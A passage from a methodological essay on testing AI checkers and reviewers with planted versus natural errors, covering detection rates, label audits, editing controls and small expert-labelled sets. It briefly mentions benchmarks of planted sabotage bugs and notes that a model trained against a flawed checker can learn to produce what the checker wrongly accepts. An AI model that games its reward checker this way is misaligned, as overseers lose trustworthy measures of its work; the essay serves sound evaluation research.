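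The detection rate was 98.2% for planted bugs and 94.4% for real ones, so a team that relies on the reviewer to keep bugs out of a chip would miss about three times as many as the planted set suggested. The real bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are weaker than the best reviewers in the study, so the gap could be larger for bugs written by a current frontier model. The design rules out differences between problems as the cause of the gap, but not a difference in the mix of bug types.

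Changing the source would barely affect the ranking of these reviewers. On the main set of 114 designs, eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while their false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Their overall accuracy therefore depends mostly on how they judge correct code, which stays the same whichever bugs the tester uses. The answer format also mattered more than the source. When Mahmud asked for reasoning before the verdict rather than after, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. A comparison of sources therefore has to keep the prompt and output format fixed.

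#### Checking the labels and the reasons

Natural errors need an audit as much as planted ones do. Mahmud inspected programs that had narrowly failed their tests and found six that were equivalent to the correct version and had failed only because of how the simulator worked. These six accounted for half of the missed bugs on the original 120 designs. Before the audit, most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs made by one specially trained code model, but all of those apparent misses came from three of the mislabelled cases. Wrong labels on natural errors can therefore make the source appear to change the score when it doesn't.

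A change meant to plant an error can leave the reasoning correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* keeps a planted bug only if the altered program fails its tests. Written reasoning usually has no such test, so someone has to check a sample of the changes by hand.

A tester should also ask the checker for its reason, because a checker that rejects nearly everything will be right about many flawed traces by accident. Mahmud had two models classify the explanations, with a third to settle disagreements and a person to check every explanation that they judged false. In 94% of the 1,309 correct rejections, the explanation identified the real bug. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explaining only 41%. This check takes little extra work for planted errors, because the tester already knows the right explanation.

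#### Controls for editing

The simplest control is the same trace without the error. In the text-to-SQL study, the experimenters rescored all 480 answers before planting errors in them, and the software withheld between 33% and 42% of each group. With the errors planted, it withheld 75% of the answers with a wrong aggregate, such as a total where the question asked for an average, but it had withheld 38% of those same answers when they were correct. Of the 37 it had let through when correct, it withheld 26 after the error was planted.

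In a similar control, the software also withheld 35.7% of the model's correct answers, so it was only slightly more likely to stop a natural error than a correct answer.

To find out whether a checker reacts to signs of editing, the tester needs control traces with harmless edits, such as a reworded step with the same meaning, because untouched originals can't show this. The same model or person needs to make the harmless edits and the planted errors, in the same part of the trace. Suppose a checker rejects 70% of traces with a planted error, 10% of untouched traces and 25% of harmlessly edited ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80% with the untouched traces as controls, but 72.5% with the edited ones. The difference comes from its reaction to the editing. Paraphrasing is a reasonable harmless edit, but von Recum and colleagues found that it can affect models by itself, which is why a test needs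 this control.

In PRMBench, GPT-4o edited only the flawed traces, so the correct alternative solutions don't control for the effects of editing. A checker that accepts those solutions might still flag the edited traces because of GPT-4o's style rather than their errors.

A classifier can test directly for marks of editing. McAleese and colleagues trained one on code with planted bugs, but the larger versions may have been detecting the bugs rather than signs of editing. A small classifier that can't solve the problems is better suited to this test. If it can separate harmlessly edited traces from untouched ones on problems it hasn't seen, the edits leave marks that a checker could notice or learn to detect. A larger model might still detect marks that the small classifier misses.

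Asking human readers whether errors look natural is a weaker test. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* showed experienced Python programmers 100 of its own planted bugs and 100 from DebugBench, another test set, and asked which had occurred naturally. They were right 55% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing. But the paper describes DebugBench as synthetic too, so the programmers were probably comparing planted bugs with other planted bugs. To show that planted bugs look natural, the test would need to include natural errors from a known model.

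Testers can also rate how believable each planted error is and report results by rating. *BuggyMLE* (2026) plants bugs in machine-learning code and rates them from 1 to 5. A bug rated 1 is open sabotage with an invented comment to justify it, while a bug rated 4 or 5 closely resembles an honest mistake. If detection falls steadily as the rating rises, the average over all the bugs probably overstates how well the model detects honest mistakes. Even a high rating doesn't guarantee that a model would make the mistake. Wu and colleagues' program could reproduce nearly all of a model's multiplication mistakes, but models trained on the program's errors still missed many natural ones.

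#### A small set of natural errors

A small set of expert-labelled natural errors can show how far off a score on planted errors is. With 100 errors and a true detection rate of 30%, the estimate would usually fall within 9 points of the truth. That is precise enough to reject both the planted score of 80% and the reweighted score of 50% in the invented example. Experts can also sort the same errors by type to estimate how common each type is among natural errors and get a rough detection rate for the common types.

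A set this small can't settle close comparisons, since separating two checkers that are 5 points apart could take several hundred errors. At the standard set by Pandit and colleagues, 100 flawed traces would take about 250 hours, though shorter or easier traces would take far less time.

The errors should come from a random sample of current models' work. If the tester keeps only the errors that existing checkers miss, those checkers will score too low. Mahmud offers a hard set of 22 designs that at least half of the twelve reviewers got wrong, but intends it for future models because it would give biased estimates for the reviewers used to select it.

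### Choosing a source for the purpose

Planted errors are best for finding out why a checker misses a mistake. A tester can take one trace and change only whether the mistake is repeated later, whether it contradicts another step, or who appears to have written it. Natural errors differ in too many ways at once to isolate one cause. The tester should report the difference in score between versions, because the score on any one version depends on how hard the tester made the errors.

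Testers often adjust that difficulty until the scores look useful. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* dropped simple rule-based edits after the best models scored at least 90% on them in a pilot. These decisions make sense for a test meant to separate models, but they also mean that GPT-5.5's score of 71 out of 100 doesn't estimate the share of real errors it would find. A tester who stopped adjusting earlier or later would have produced a different score.

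A mixture of sources is safer than any single source for comparing checkers. Planted errors make it practical to test many examples of each type, and natural errors show whether the checkers rank the same way outside the planted set. If one checker has a higher detection rate on every type and from every source, with no more false alarms, the tester can recommend it without knowing the exact mix in use. If two checkers have different strengths, the tester should report the mix at which one overtakes the other, such as the two-thirds share of slips in the example above. A user who knows what kind of mistakes to expect can then choose between them.

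To predict how well a checker will perform in use, a test needs natural errors from the model it will check, on the kind of problems it will check. This matters most when the checker supplies the reward in training, because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of such training, finds that the harm depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. The checker's errors also change as the model improves, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy later. The review recommends testing the checker on the model's own outputs and searching for mistakes that the checker accepts. A developer would have to repeat this during training, with new expert labels each time, because the old labels describe mistakes that the model may no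 longer make.
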